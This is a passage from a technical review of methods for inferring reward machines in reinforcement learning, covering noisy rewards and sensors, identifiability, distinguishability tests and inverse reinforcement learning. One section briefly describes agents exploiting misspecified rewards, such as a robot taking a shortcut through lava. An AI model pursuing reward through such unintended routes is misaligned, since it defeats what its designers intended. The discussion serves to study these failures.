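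Corazza and colleagues prove that the agent's policy becomes optimal in the limit if it keeps exploring. They ran the algorithm ten times on each of two tasks and compared it with two alternatives. One was Xu and colleagues' learner, which does not account for noise. The other replayed every contradictory trajectory several times and averaged the rewards before inferring a machine.

In the mining task, the new algorithm reached an optimal policy faster than the averaging method, which made 20 replays per contradiction. Xu and colleagues' learner inferred larger and larger machines until it ran out of time. The other task was a farming cycle of planting, watering, harvesting and selling, in which the field's condition changes at random. The new algorithm learned an optimal policy there too, while the averaging method got stuck trying to collect just five samples of the same trajectory. All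 three methods performed equally well on versions of the tasks without noise.

The farming result is more relevant to Hyde and Santos's problem because the learner had no event labels and learned from raw transitions. It suggests that a learner can tolerate noise without labeled events, although ε must still be known.

### When chance turns success into failure

A noise bound helps little if the noise is as large as the reward. *Inferring Probabilistic Reward Machines from Non-Markovian Reward Signals for Reinforcement Learning* (Dohmen, Topper and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a coffee machine that makes weak coffee 10% of the time. The office rejects weak coffee, so a delivery earns either 1 or 0. The bound ε would have to be 0.5, and a one-state machine that predicts 0.5 for every arrival at the office would then fit all the data, including arrivals without coffee.

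In a probabilistic reward machine, the next machine state is random. For example, getting coffee leads to a "good coffee" state with probability 0.9 and a "weak coffee" state with probability 0.1. Rewards must come from a finite set, so this model suits outcomes such as acceptance and rejection better than fluctuating prices.

Dohmen and colleagues learn these machines with a version of L*, the algorithm that asks for the rewards of chosen event sequences. Because the same sequence can now earn different rewards, the agent repeats it and counts how often each reward occurs. Two histories lead to different machine states if, after the same continuation, the frequency of some reward differs by more than

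√(½ ln(2/C)) · (1/√N + 1/√N′)

where N and N′ are the numbers of samples for the two histories. C is a confidence level, for which they suggest 1 divided by the cube of the total number of samples. If the agent had no other data, it would need about 33 visits to the office with coffee and 33 without to establish that coffee matters. To distinguish a coffee machine that fails 10% of the time from one that never fails, it would need about 5,750 deliveries from each.

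The algorithm converges in the limit to a correct machine, at least for the event sequences that the environment permits. In the coffee task, Dohmen and colleagues wrote a machine with five states, but the algorithm learned an equivalent one with four. The learned machine has a single state for coffee of either quality and emits a reward of 1 at the office with an estimated probability of 0.91. One state is enough because the agent cannot tell whether the coffee is weak until the office accepts or rejects it.

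One can instead move the randomness into the environment and keep the reward machine deterministic. For an environment with m states and a probabilistic machine with n, Dohmen and colleagues give a construction with mn environment states and on the order of 2ⁿ machine states. They describe an exponential increase as necessary, but their theorem shows only that a machine of this size is sufficient.

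The experiments were small, and each took less than a minute on a laptop. Running time grew exponentially with the number of machine states. The algorithm also performed poorly on larger maps where some events were rare, because it could not distinguish impossible sequences from untried ones.

### Unreliable event detectors

Sometimes the rewards are reliable but the labels are not. In Hyde and Santos's setting, an example would be an agent that misreads its own position. *Robust Reward Machine Learning and Execution in Noisy Environments* presents Prob-IRM, a method for learning from event detectors that make mistakes. The method assumes that the agent always knows whether an episode ended in success or failure.

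Even an accurate detector can give weak evidence of a rare event. Suppose an office map has 108 squares, two of which have coffee machines, and a coffee sensor is right 99% of the time on both kinds of square. When the sensor fires, the probability of coffee is only 0.65, because the other 106 squares produce so many false alarms. Prob-IRM therefore keeps a probability for each machine state, such as 0.65 for "has coffee" and 0.35 for "no coffee yet", and passes them to the neural network that chooses actions.

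To learn the machine, Prob-IRM samples ten possible versions of each recorded trace, using each event's estimated probability to decide whether to include it. Each distinct version becomes a training example, and the penalty for getting it wrong is larger for versions that come up more often. The rule learner ILASP looks for the machine with the lowest combined cost of errors and complexity.

Deepening fails here because, with finite penalties, a machine of any size counts as a solution. A search that started with a small machine would stop immediately and treat any data the machine did not fit as noise. Prob-IRM instead allows up to ten states from the start.

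With finite penalties, the learner may also never settle on one reward machine. In the paper's example, visiting either A or B completes the task, but adding an edge for the second location carries a larger penalty than ignoring the episodes that end there. As the agent alternates between the two, the learner can switch forever between "visit A" and "visit B". The paper describes this as unlikely in practice, since each switch needs more new data than the last and trained agents tend to repeat similar routes.

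The main Officeworld experiments used one unreliable sensor for the coffee task and the patrol, and two for the coffee-and-mail task. Detections were correct 100%, 90% or 80% of the time, depending on the experiment. Prob-IRM learned the coffee task and the coffee-and-mail task at all three levels. It learned the patrol at 100% and 90% but was less successful at 80%, where one set of maps was especially difficult. The learner of Furelos-Blanco and colleagues, which assumes every label is correct, did well on all three tasks without noise but failed to converge on the patrol when there was noise.

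Longer tasks are harder because the chance of recording a success without any sensor errors falls exponentially with the number of events. With 80% accurate sensors, performance began to decline when the agent had to visit four locations in order and dropped sharply at five.

Prob-IRM can also become overconfident because it treats every sensor reading as independent evidence. If the agent stays on one square while the coffee sensor fires three times, the probability of "has coffee" rises from 0.65 to 0.88 and then 0.96. But if something about that square is causing a false alarm, the repeated readings add no information.

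### A correct machine that is useless for acting

Weak coffee is a harmless hidden environment state, since the agent could do nothing about it. Other hidden states affect what the agent should do next. In the cookie task of Toro Icarte and colleagues, pressing a button makes a cookie appear in the green or blue room, but the agent sees only what is in its current room. Pressing the button again removes any uneaten cookie and places a new one at random.

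The rewards in this task are Markov, since eating a cookie always earns 1 and everything else earns 0. The data therefore contain no reward conflicts, and ARMDPQ-Learning would never replace its initial one-state machine. That machine predicts every reward correctly but stores no information about the past. In the hallway, the agent sees the same thing whether it should press the button, check the blue room or go to the green room.

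Toro Icarte and colleagues use this task to compare three ways of choosing a machine:

| Criterion | States in the chosen machine | What the states record |
|---|---|---|
| Fewest states that predict the rewards | 1 | nothing |
| Highest return from the machine's best policy | 3 | whether to press the button, check the blue room or go to the green room |
| Best prediction of the next observation | 4 | no cookie, cookie in an unknown room, cookie in the green room, or cookie in the blue room |

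Choosing a machine by return serves the agent's goal most directly, but the learner would have to find the best policy for every candidate. Toro Icarte and colleagues judge that this takes too much computation, so they choose by prediction instead.

### Perfect reward machines

They call a reward machine perfect if its state and the current observation contain everything in the history that helps predict what happens next. Formally, for every trajectory that any policy could produce,

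Pr(oₜ₊₁, rₜ | o₀, a₀, …, oₜ, aₜ) = Pr(oₜ₊₁, rₜ | oₜ, xₜ, aₜ)

where oₜ, aₜ and rₜ are the observation, action and reward at step t, and xₜ is the machine state. The four-state cookie machine meets this definition. Once the agent has pressed the button and found the blue room empty, for example, the machine's state implies that the cookie is in the green room, and no further detail of the history would improve the prediction.

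If the reward machine is perfect, a policy that is optimal over pairs of observation and machine state is also optimal for the original task. A perfect machine exists whenever the agent can reach only finitely many belief states. A belief state gives the probability of each environment state given the history.

Estimating all these probabilities would be costly, especially if the observations are images. Toro Icarte and colleagues therefore use event labels, and ask only which labels can come next. Their objective,

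Σ log |N(xₜ, σₜ)|

summed over all recorded steps, is lower when fewer different labels have followed the current label σₜ in the current machine state. With unlimited data from an agent that keeps trying every action, any perfect machine within the size limit minimises this sum.

However, a machine that minimises the sum need not be perfect, because the objective does not account for how likely each label is. Suppose one button put the cookie in the blue room 90% of the time and another did so only 10% of the time. The cookie could be in either room after either button, so remembering which one the agent had pressed would not lower the sum.

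The objective also depends on rewards only when they affect the labels. In the corridor, carrying coffee doesn't change where the agent can go next, so a one-state machine scores as well as the two-state machine the task needs. Hyde and Santos's program has the opposite weakness. It finds the memory that explains the coffee rewards but not the memory that would help an agent find a cookie.

Toro Icarte and colleagues note that the reward can always be part of the observation. In the corridor, arriving at the office with a reward of 1 would then have a different label from arriving with 0, and the two-state machine would score better. But when rewards are left out of the observation, noisy rewards cannot enlarge the machine or leave the search without a solution, because the learner fills in the machine's rewards at the end by averaging the recorded ones. Including the reward gives up this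 advantage.

### A separate machine for transitions

Wu and colleagues use two machines, one for rewards and one for observations. In their main example, an agent moves between a corridor and three rooms and sees only which one it is in. One room contains a key, another is locked and contains a toilet, and the third contains a sofa. The agent earns a reward of 1 for sitting on the sofa after it has reached the toilet, but if it sits down before that, the episode ends without a reward.

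The smallest reward machine for this task has two states, which record whether the agent has reached the toilet but not whether it has the key. Going up from the corridor takes the agent into the locked room if it has the key and otherwise leaves it in place, so an agent with only this machine cannot tell whether to try the door or fetch the key.

A transition machine fills the gap. It changes state in response to events, as a reward machine does, but its output is the next observation:

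o′ = δ(q, o, a)

where q is the transition machine's state, o is the current observation and a is the action. For this task, it needs two states, "has the key" and "does not have the key". An agent that tracks the observation and the states of both machines has a Markov decision process again. Hyde and Santos's program could in principle infer a transition machine too, if it looked for records with the same observation and action but different next observations, instead of different rewards.

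Hidden transitions can also complicate the reward machine. Suppose the agent earned 1 just for entering the locked room. Going up from the corridor would then earn 1 with the key and 0 without it. Wu and colleagues' reward machine predicts rewards from the observation and action alone, so it would have to track the key. Hyde and Santos's program also uses the next state, which would be the locked room when the move earns 1 and the corridor when it earns 0. The rewards would not conflict, so nothing would require the program's reward machine to track the key, and the agent would again lack the memory it needs.

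To keep the reward machine small, Wu and colleagues infer the transition machine first and add its state to every recorded observation. They then infer the reward machine from the expanded data, using their merging algorithm DB-RPNI for both. They tested the effect of adding the state on a randomly generated 25 × 25 grid, where past events determine which squares the agent can enter:

| Traces | Reward machine states, with the transition machine's state added | Reward machine states, without it | Time with it (seconds) | Time without it (seconds) |
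|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 2 | 218 | 412 | 26,977 |
| 10,000 | 2 | 15 | 4,175 | 4,253 |

The transition machine had seven states in all four runs. Pairing these with the two reward states gives 14 combinations, so 15 states is about the size one would expect for a reward machine that had to track both hidden transitions and rewards. That makes 15 a better measure of how much hidden transitions enlarge the reward machine than 218, which also reflects a shortage of data. With the added information, 1,000 traces were enough to find the two-state machine.

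This comparison is about the size of the reward machine, not the agent's performance. In a separate test on the same kind of grid, a Q-learning agent that tracked both machines reached an optimal policy, but Wu and colleagues do not report how an agent performs without the transition machine.

Wu and colleagues' method is also limited to deterministic environments, which excludes the cookie task. After the agent presses the button and walks to the green room, it sometimes finds a cookie there and sometimes does not, even when its history is the same. A deterministic transition machine can produce only one observation for a given history, just as a reward machine can produce only one reward. They suggest using probabilistic automata to extend the method to such environments.

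## Which reward machines the data can tell apart

Several reward machines can fit the same data, even if every recorded reward is correct and the agent sees the whole state of the environment. Sometimes more data would rule out all but one of them, but in other cases several would still fit however much data the learner collected. A machine is identifiable if enough data of the available kind would rule out every other machine. Whether it is identifiable depends on what the environment permits and on how the agent behaves while collecting the data.

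### Four sources of ambiguity

The numbering of machine states other than u₁ and the names of inferred event labels are arbitrary, so no data could distinguish one version from another. Shehab and colleagues remove some of these duplicates by fixing the label of one environment state in advance.

A machine may also contain equivalent states, which Xu and colleagues define as states from which every sequence of events produces the same rewards. The smallest consistent machine has no such duplicates, since merging them would give a smaller machine. When Xu and colleagues' agent adopts a new machine, it avoids some relearning by copying the Q-values of any old state that has an equivalent in the new one, whereas ARMDPQ-Learning resets all Q-values.

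Machines can also differ only on event sequences that the environment never produces. In the coffee task, for example, the episode ends on delivery, so no trajectory can show whether the machine should then stay in u₂, as Hyde and Santos's program selects, or return to u₁. If the designer later let episodes continue, a machine that stayed in u₂ would predict another reward of 1 each time the agent left the office and came back, even if it had not fetched more coffee.

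In a typical run of Xu and colleagues' self-driving car experiment, the inferred machine differed from the designers' machine but gave the same rewards for every sequence that the roads allowed. Shehab, Aspeel and Ozay (2025), in *Learning Reward Machines from Partially Observed Optimal Policies*, call the underlying problem partial reachability, which means that a given environment may not trigger every transition of the machine.

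Triggers that always occur together cause a similar ambiguity. Suppose a bell rings whenever the agent picks up coffee. A learner with detectors for both events could use either one as the trigger in its machine, and both machines would predict every reward correctly until the bell broke. In the corridor, entering and leaving the coffee cell are such a pair, because an agent that enters the cell must leave it to reach the office.

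Finally, the policy that collects the data may avoid some histories that the environment permits. If an agent always fetches coffee before the mail, its data cannot eliminate the three-state machine that recognises only that order. This is also why the data did not eliminate the rule about passing the gate.

| Source of ambiguity | Can it cause wrong reward predictions in this environment? | What would resolve it |
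|---|---|---|
| Renamed machine states | no | nothing, but the choice makes no difference |
| Event sequences the environment never produces | no | a changed environment |
| Triggers that always occur together | no | an environment in which they come apart |
| Histories the policy never generates | yes | a different policy |

Only the last row matters for getting an agent to do well in the environment where it learned. The two rows above it also matter to someone who wants to reuse the machine elsewhere or read it as a description of the task.

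### What Theorem 1 proves

Hyde and Santos offer a theorem in support of using the abstract product to choose actions. Let rₙ be the reward recorded at step n of trajectory m, and let Tₙ be the probability that the environment makes that step's transition, given the state and action. They define a weighted sum of the recorded rewards,

RS = Σₙ rₙ Tₙ,

and a corresponding sum for the product,

ARS = Σₙ Σᵢ Σⱼ rₙ Tₙ O(m, n, i, j).

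Theorem 1 states that RS = ARS for every recorded trajectory. To prove it, note that rₙ and Tₙ do not depend on i or j, so they can move outside the inner sums:

ARS = Σₙ rₙ Tₙ [ Σᵢ Σⱼ O(m, n, i, j) ].

The expression in brackets is 1, because the program gives each step exactly one edge. What remains is RS, which completes the proof.

The proof does not require trajectories to start in u₁, consecutive steps to join up, the machine to have one successor for each move, or each edge to have one reward. The theorem therefore holds even for assignments that break all four conditions. In the corridor example, which has two trajectories and four recorded steps, 256 assignments give each step exactly one edge. The theorem holds for all 256, but only eight satisfy the remaining constraints.

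One of the 256 keeps the machine in u₁ throughout. The move from hall to office then earns 1 in one trajectory and 0 in the other from the same machine state, which is the conflict the program is supposed to resolve. The two sums are still equal, both 1 for the first trajectory and both 0 for the second.

This happens because the reward in ARS is the recorded one. A more demanding theorem would replace rₙ with the reward that the machine predicts. It would need the constraint that each edge has one reward, since otherwise the machine's prediction would not be unique. But even this version would only restate that the machine fits the recorded data, which is also true of the gate machine.

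The weighted sum also differs from an expected return. Suppose the floor is slippery, and a trajectory consists of two moves that each succeed with probability 0.9. If the second move earns a reward of 1, the weighted sum is 0.9, but the agent completes both moves with probability 0.81. The sum also leaves out the discount factor. Most importantly, choosing a policy requires comparing what would happen under different policies, including some that lead to unrecorded trajectories.

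The theorem depends almost entirely on the added condition that the recorded trajectories are representative. Hyde and Santos acknowledge that this condition may fail and suggest treating each inferred machine as a hypothesis for the agent to test, which justifies their algorithm better than the theorem does.

### Correct predictions on every feasible history

A learner needs a machine that predicts the right reward for every transition that could follow any history the environment can produce. Wu and colleagues call such a machine resolvent. Solving the product of the environment and a resolvent machine solves the original task, even if the machine differs from the designer's.

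A finite amount of data can be enough to ensure this property. If the true machine and a wrong one run side by side as the agent moves, each moment is described by three things: the environment state and the states of the two machines. If any trajectory exposes the wrong machine, the shortest one that does never repeats a combination of these three, because cutting out the steps between repeats would give a shorter trajectory that exposes the same error. Its length is therefore at most |S| × K × K′, where |S| is the number of environment states and K and K′ are the numbers of states in the two machines.

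The smallest consistent machine is never larger than the true one, so K′ is at most K. The limit is 3 × 2 × 2 = 12 steps for the corridor and 1,728 steps for a map of 108 squares with a four-state machine. If the data contained every feasible trajectory up to that length, the smallest consistent machine would also predict correctly on all longer ones. Shehab and colleagues (2026) prove a limit of the same form for the harder case in which the learner sees no rewards.

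Xu and colleagues give a far higher limit for their agent, which reads event labels. Their proof turns the environment into an automaton that reads only labels. Because several squares may share a label, this automaton keeps track of every set of places the agent might be, which can make it exponentially larger than the map. They conclude that the agent's machine becomes correct in the limit if episodes can last at least

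2^(|S| + 1) × (K + 1) − 1

steps. This is 47 for the corridor and about 3 × 10³³ for the map of 108 squares. Such long episodes are unnecessary, because the argument about cutting out repeated combinations also works for machines that read labels: each environment transition has only one label. In Xu and colleagues' own experiments on a map of that size, episodes lasted at most 1,000 steps and the agent still reached an optimal policy.

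A learner needs only enough trajectories to rule out every wrong machine it might otherwise choose, not every trajectory up to these limits. Structure completeness is one way to guarantee this for an algorithm that merges states. The data must also fill in every row of the machine's table. The two trajectories in the four-step example fill only four of the eight rows that can arise in the corridor, counting bumps into the end walls.

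Random actions will eventually produce the missing trajectories, but this can take a very long time. If an agent acts randomly 10% of the time and has four directions to choose from, the probability that it moves in a particular direction its policy wouldn't choose is 0.025. It makes five such moves in a row, each in a specified direction, about once in 100 million attempts. Hyde and Santos's Officeworld runs lasted 100,000 episodes.

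### When more data cannot help

Many datasets come from a policy that never tries some actions. *Exact Distinguishability in Non-Markovian Decision Processes* (Murjani and Patel, 2026) shows how to determine whether data from such a policy could ever tell two candidate models apart.

Their models are regular decision processes, in which a finite automaton tracks the history and its current state affects what the agent observes next. Each model assigns a probability to every observation, given the automaton's state and the agent's action. Multiplying these probabilities along a history h gives its likelihood, L(h). Two models are equivalent relative to a policy if they assign the same likelihood to every history the policy can generate.

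Suppose someone initially considers model M three times as likely as model M′. After history h, the odds are 3 × L(h) / L′(h) by Bayes's rule, where L(h) and L′(h) are the likelihoods of h under the two models. If the models are equivalent relative to the policy, the likelihoods cancel and the odds stay at 3 to 1, however many observations there are. Murjani and Patel verified this result with the proof checker Lean; the proof takes one line. In practice, odds that will never change are easy to mistake for odds that are changing slowly.

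The problem can remain even if the policy visits every state of the automaton. Murjani and Patel show this with a T-maze in which an agent can either wait or run. At the first step, the agent sees "left" or "right" with equal probability. In one model, the automaton stores this cue, and running later shows it again. The other model has no memory, and running shows left or right at random. Waiting shows left or right at random in both models.

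An agent that always waits reaches each of the two memory states with probability 1/2, so it covers the whole automaton, but it learns nothing about which model is right. If it saw "left" and then ran, the memory model would predict "left" with certainty, and the other model would give "left" a probability of 1/2. A match would double the odds in favour of the memory model, and a mismatch would rule it out.

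Similarly, in the coffee task, an agent that walks back and forth between the coffee machine and the hall visits both u₁ and u₂, but a one-state machine that always emits 0 fits everything the agent records. The agent has to go to the office with coffee to learn that the reward depends on memory.

### A test that names the missing experiment

Murjani and Patel's test runs both automata in parallel and explores every pair of states that the policy can reach. At each pair, it checks whether the two models give different probabilities to some observation after an action the policy might take. If it finds such a pair, it returns the pair and the action. Otherwise, no amount of data from the policy can tell the models apart.

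The coffee-first agent shows how this works. The table runs the true four-state machine alongside the three-state machine that recognises only the coffee-first order, whose states are v₁, v₂ and v₃:

| Events so far | True machine | Three-state machine | Reward at the office, true machine | Reward at the office, three-state machine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | neither item | v₁ | 0 | 0 |
| coffee | coffee only | v₂ | 0 | 0 |
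| coffee, mail | both items | v₃ | 1 | 1 |
| mail | mail only | v₁ | 0 | 0 |
| mail, coffee | both items | v₂ | 1 | 0 |

A policy that always fetches coffee first reaches only the pairs in the first three rows, where the machines agree, so the test shows that data from this policy cannot separate them. When the test is run again with a policy that may also fetch the mail first, the search reaches the last row and returns the action of going to the office. The experiment that separates the machines is therefore to fetch the mail, then the coffee, and deliver both.

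The test's running time is proportional to |Q| × |Q′| × |A| × |O|, where Q and Q′ are the state sets of the two models, A is the set of actions and O is the set of observations. It does not depend on episode length, whereas the time needed to check every history grows exponentially with episode length. On a problem with about a million pairs of states, the test certified equivalence in 4.65 seconds. It also agreed with a brute-force check on all 3,700 pairs of models that Murjani and Patel tried.

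This running time assumes that the policy has the same set of possible actions after every history. The coffee-first policy violates this assumption because it goes to the mail room only once it has coffee. The search then also has to track the policy's memory, which multiplies the running time by the number of memory states.

Murjani and Patel's models have no separate reward function, so they represent rewards by treating each observation as a pair of what the agent sees next and the reward it receives. The test can then distinguish two machines that predict the same next state but different rewards. This works whenever rewards take finitely many values, as they do for any reward machine that reads a finite set of transitions. It doesn't work for continuously varying rewards, such as the ore prices in the mining task.

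Comparing two reward machines for the same environment is easier than the general problem of comparing two models. Estimating a model's probabilities from counts introduces small errors that make almost any two models look different, so Murjani and Patel have to add a tolerance to the test. Two candidate reward machines share the environment's transition probabilities, which cancel, so the test depends only on which transitions are possible. Because rewards are deterministic, one separating trajectory is enough to eliminate at least one candidate.

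The test shows whether separation is possible, but not how likely it is in a given number of episodes. Murjani and Patel studied this likelihood in corridors where the models disagreed only after the agent took a particular sequence of actions. With two actions to choose from, random behaviour produces a particular d-step sequence with probability of about 2⁻ᵈ. With eight steps and five trajectories, a planned experiment gave on average about 1,000-to-1 evidence for the right model, while random exploration gave almost none. On their four main test problems, where the required sequences had two to four steps, random exploration did as well as the planned experiment.

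Trying the neglected action more often does not always help. In one of those problems, an agent playing slot machines unlocks the highest reward by playing arm 1 and then arm 2, and the original policy never plays arm 2. Always playing arm 2 reveals nothing either, because the agent then never plays arm 1. Choosing the most informative next action also fails, since neither action is informative alone. Similarly, in the mail-first experiment, visiting the mail room reveals nothing until the agent has also fetched coffee and reached the office.

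Learning algorithms for regular decision processes often assume that their data are informative enough. *Tractable Offline Learning of Regular Decision Processes* (2024) defines a measure called distinguishability, which compares what can follow from any two automaton states that the policy reaches at the same time step. Murjani and Patel calculated an earlier version of this measure for their four problems. It was exactly zero for three, so the assumption failed. In the fourth, the policy reached only one state at each time step, so there were no states to compare and the assumption held trivially, but the data still could not separate the two candidate models.

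The test's main limitation for reward machine inference is that someone has to supply the two candidates. Murjani and Patel leave open how to tell whether a dataset singles out one model from a class. A learner that uses Hyde and Santos's program could get a second candidate by solving it again with the first solution excluded, then use the test to look for an experiment that separates the two. The learner would then be searching for a contradiction instead of waiting for one, although it would still compare only two machines at a time.

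### Whether a high return shows that the agent has learned the state

People often judge what an agent has learned by its return. Hyde and Santos write that their agents' optimal performance in Officeworld suggests "that a meaningful representation was learned". In *When Does Reward Teach State?*, Allchin (2026) tests this kind of inference on neural networks, using small automata whose true state the experimenter knows at every step.

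In each task, an automaton reads a sequence of symbols. At each step, the agent has a 1/2 chance of choosing the next symbol; otherwise the environment picks one at random. The agent sees every symbol but not the automaton's state, and it earns a reward of 1 if the automaton ends in an accepting state. In the parity task, for example, the agent earns the reward if the sequence contains an even number of 1s.

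Allchin calculates the best possible success rate by working backwards from the last step, and reports the agent's success rate as a fraction of it. In the parity task, an agent that knows the state can guarantee success if it controls the last symbol and otherwise succeeds half the time, so the best possible rate is 75%. Random play succeeds 50% of the time, which is 67% of the best possible rate. To test whether the network has learned the state, Allchin trains a linear classifier, called a probe, to read the state from the network's internal activity. The probe counts as successful if its accuracy is at least halfway between the accuracy of always guessing the most common state and 100%.

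The main experiment used 153 randomly generated automata with three to seven states, and five training runs on each. When Allchin trained the networks to predict the state directly, they could represent it in every case. When they learned from rewards alone, the results depended on the type of automaton. In a permutation automaton, no symbol takes two different states to the same next state, so the previous state can always be worked out from the current state and the last symbol.

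| Type of automaton | Number | Probe failed | Probe succeeded, but reward below 85% of best | Probe succeeded, reward at least 85% of best |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Permutation | 103 | 86 | 8 | 9 |
| Other | 50 | 20 | 13 | 17 |

The network earned at least 85% of the best possible reward on 28 automata. The probe succeeded on 26 of these, shown in the last column, and failed on the other two, out of 106 automata on which it failed overall. A high return was therefore good evidence in these tasks that the network had learned the state, but not proof. A low return was harder to interpret, because the network had sometimes learned the state and still chose its actions poorly.

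On the coffee-and-mail task, by contrast, probably eight of Hyde and Santos's ten runs ended with an optimal policy but a machine that was too small. A likely reason is that the agent has more control in this task. In Allchin's tasks the environment determines half the symbols, so the agent has to deal with histories it would not have chosen. An Officeworld agent chooses every move, so it can settle into one order of errands and never need the memory that the other order requires.

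Allchin's warning about permutation automata does not apply to the machines in Hyde and Santos's experiments, which change state but can never return to a state they have left. In a finite permutation automaton, repeating any event often enough always brings the machine back to where it started. But the probe also failed on 20 of the 50 automata outside this class, so not being a permutation automaton does not guarantee success.

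The results also depend on the training method and how long training lasts. On a task that counts in threes, five times as much training with a weak algorithm raised the reward from 51% to 95% of the best possible, and the probe's results also improved. The same extra training made no difference on the parity task. A successful probe shows that the state can be read from the network, but not that the network uses it to choose actions. When Allchin edited the activity that encoded the state in five networks trained on one task, the chosen action changed as expected in 4% to 47% of cases, compared with 4% to 7% for random edits of the same size.

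An inferred reward machine has explicit states and transitions, so anyone can inspect them without a probe. Someone who knows the true machine can also run the two in parallel and look for a feasible history on which they disagree. In the coffee-and-mail task, this comparison checks only five pairs of states to find an error that 100,000 episodes of optimal or near-optimal behaviour can leave undetected.

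## From the recorded reward to the intended one

An inferred reward machine can predict the correct reward after every possible history and still not describe what the designer wanted. The designer has some behaviour in mind and writes a rule that assigns rewards, and the learner infers a machine from those rewards. With enough data, the machine matches the rule, but the recorded rewards contain no evidence about whether the rule matches the designer's intention.

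### A missing penalty

Hyde and Santos came across a case of this in Officeworld. In the code they adapted, stepping on a plant, one of the map's decorations, ended the episode with a reward of 0. They changed the reward to −1 to deter the agent. If their learner had fit the original rewards perfectly, it would have reproduced the 0.

The original designers may have chosen 0 deliberately, since the agent already loses any reward it could still have earned when the episode ends. If every move succeeds, an agent with a reward in reach avoids plants whether breaking one earns 0 or −1. The difference matters when moves can fail. Suppose the shortest route to the office begins beside a plant, with a 5% chance of slipping onto it, and a safe route takes two steps longer. Let V be the value of the short route if the agent doesn't slip. With γ = 0.95, the safe route is worth 0.95²V, or about 0.90V.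 If breaking a plant earns 0, the short route is worth 0.95V, so the agent takes the risk. If breaking a plant earns −1, the short route is worth 0.95V − 0.05, which is less than 0.90V because V is at most 1, so the agent takes the safe route.

*Specifications from Demonstrations* (Vazquez-Chanlatte, 2022) gives another example of rewards that work until conditions change. A robot with a learned Markov reward goes to a charging station and avoids the lava. When someone removes one of the stations, the same reward leads the robot to take a shortcut through the lava to another. Vazquez-Chanlatte prefers specifications that classify each behaviour as good or bad, because crossing lava then stays unacceptable however short the route, but acknowledges that people can still write down the wrong specification. Toro Icarte and colleagues likewise acknowledge that reward machines do not, in general,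 stop agents from finding unintended ways to maximise reward.

A readable machine gives people a chance to notice the mistake. If its transitions have event labels, a row that pairs "decoration" with a reward of 0 is easy to spot and question. The machines that Hyde and Santos infer are harder to check. On a map of 108 squares, a two-state machine can have 216 rows, most of them with a reward of 0. The row for a plant would look like the row for ordinary floor, with no change of state and no reward. A drawing that left out self-loops would not show it. Because the agent stores only the trajectories that contradict its current machine, the plant's square might not have a row.

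A reader with a map could work around this by marking the plants and looking up the reward for each one. That would reveal the missing penalty, but only because they already suspected that plants mattered.

### Inferring a machine from behaviour

A penalty that nobody programmed won't appear in the recorded rewards, but it might show in the behaviour of someone who understands the task. If an expert keeps walking round the plants, that is evidence that breaking them is bad, even if the code gives a reward of 0 for doing so. Inverse reinforcement learning infers a reward function from behaviour like this, without recorded rewards. Hyde and Santos suggest that reward machines could help here by showing what a decision-maker keeps track of.

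The method needs an assumption about how the expert's choices depend on the reward, and even then many rewards can explain the same behaviour. If every reward is 0, for instance, every action is optimal. Toro Icarte and colleagues describe demonstrations as a useful proxy for a task, but not a specification of it.

Topper, Velasquez and Atia (2024), in *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Non-Markovian Rewards*, look for the most probable reward machine given an expert's behaviour. Their learner knows the environment's transition probabilities, the event labels, the number of machine states and the possible reward values. For each action in the data, it also knows the expert's state s and the sequence of labels λ up to that point. Given a candidate machine R, it can therefore work out the machine's state and calculate the optimal value Q of every action. It assumes that the expert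 chooses action a with probability

P(a | s, λ, R) = exp(αQ(s, λ, a, R)) / Σ exp(αQ(s, λ, a′, R))

where the sum runs over all available actions a′. The expert usually takes the best action, and costly mistakes are exponentially rarer than cheap ones. The number α measures how reliable the expert is, and Topper and colleagues set it to 50.

Suppose an expert in the corridor goes left, right, right. Under the true reward machine, going left from the hall at the start has value 0.81 and going right has value 0.66, so the expert is almost certain to go left. Under a machine that gives a reward of 1 for any arrival at the office, going right has value 1 and going left still has value 0.81, so an expert would go left only about once in 13,000 attempts. Each of the other two moves has the same probability under both machines, so this one demonstration favours the true machine by about 13,000 to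 1.

The learner combines this likelihood with a prior, the probability assigned to each machine before any data are observed. Each transition has a prior probability of 3/5 of leaving the machine's state unchanged and 3/4 of earning 0, and in each case the alternatives share the remainder equally. In a three-state machine, a change to any particular state is therefore a third as likely as no change. The prior resembles the objective of Hyde and Santos, because each additional trigger lowers its logarithm by the same amount. However, the learner weighs the prior against the evidence from behaviour instead of requiring a perfect fit.

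There are too many machines to score individually, so the learner uses simulated annealing. It begins with a random machine and repeatedly changes a few transitions or rewards. It always accepts a change that improves the score, and sometimes accepts one that makes it worse, with probability

(likelihood ratio)^(1/T) × (prior ratio)

where each ratio compares the new machine with the old one. The temperature T starts high and falls, which lets the search move freely at first. The learner keeps the machine with the best score at the lowest temperature.

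Because T applies only to the likelihood, the prior still matters when there are thousands of recorded actions. But T stays high enough to weaken the evidence a lot. Even at T = 200, the lowest value in one of the experiments, the 13,000-to-1 evidence from the corridor would count as only 1.05 to 1. About two dozen such demonstrations would be needed to outweigh a factor of three in the prior.

Topper and colleagues tested the method on three small grids. They trained an agent on each inferred machine and scored it with the true rewards:

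| Task | Machine states | Demonstrations | Expert's average reward | Agent's average reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recharge without touching lava or being wet | 3 | 1,000 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Deliver coffee | 3 | 100 | 0.55 | 0.68 |
| Deliver strong coffee for 2 or weak coffee for 1 | 4 | 300 | 1.37 | 2.0 |

The agent could outperform the expert because the expert's actions contained deliberate noise. For the basic coffee task, the learner found exactly the right reward machine. The other machines had errors that the scores do not show.

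In the recharging task, the true rule gives no reward to a robot that recharges while wet, but the inferred machine rewards it anyway. The expert rarely recharged while wet, so the demonstrations contained little evidence of this rule. The agent still performed perfectly because there was no water on its best route. In the task with two kinds of coffee, breaking a decoration should end any chance of a reward. The inferred machine instead treats an agent that breaks one while carrying strong coffee as if it were now carrying weak coffee. Both errors are missing penalties, and a competent expert avoids the situations that would reveal them.

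The assumption about the expert allows for random mistakes but not consistent ones. If an expert didn't know where to find strong coffee and always delivered weak coffee, the learner would probably infer that strong coffee was worth no more than weak coffee. Topper and colleagues also warn that if α is too low, machines that fit the data less well can seem more plausible than the true one.

### What a change in behaviour reveals

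Shehab, Aspeel and Ozay (2025), in *Learning Reward Machines from Partially Observed Policies*, use differences in the expert's behaviour much as Hyde and Santos use reward conflicts. If the expert behaves differently in the same place after two different label sequences, the sequences must have led to different machine states. In the corridor example, an expert in the hall goes left at the start and, after fetching coffee, goes right, so the machine must have changed state.

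A prefix tree policy collects this information. It gives the probability of each action a in each environment state s after each label sequence σ:

π(a | s, σ) = π*(a | s, u(σ))

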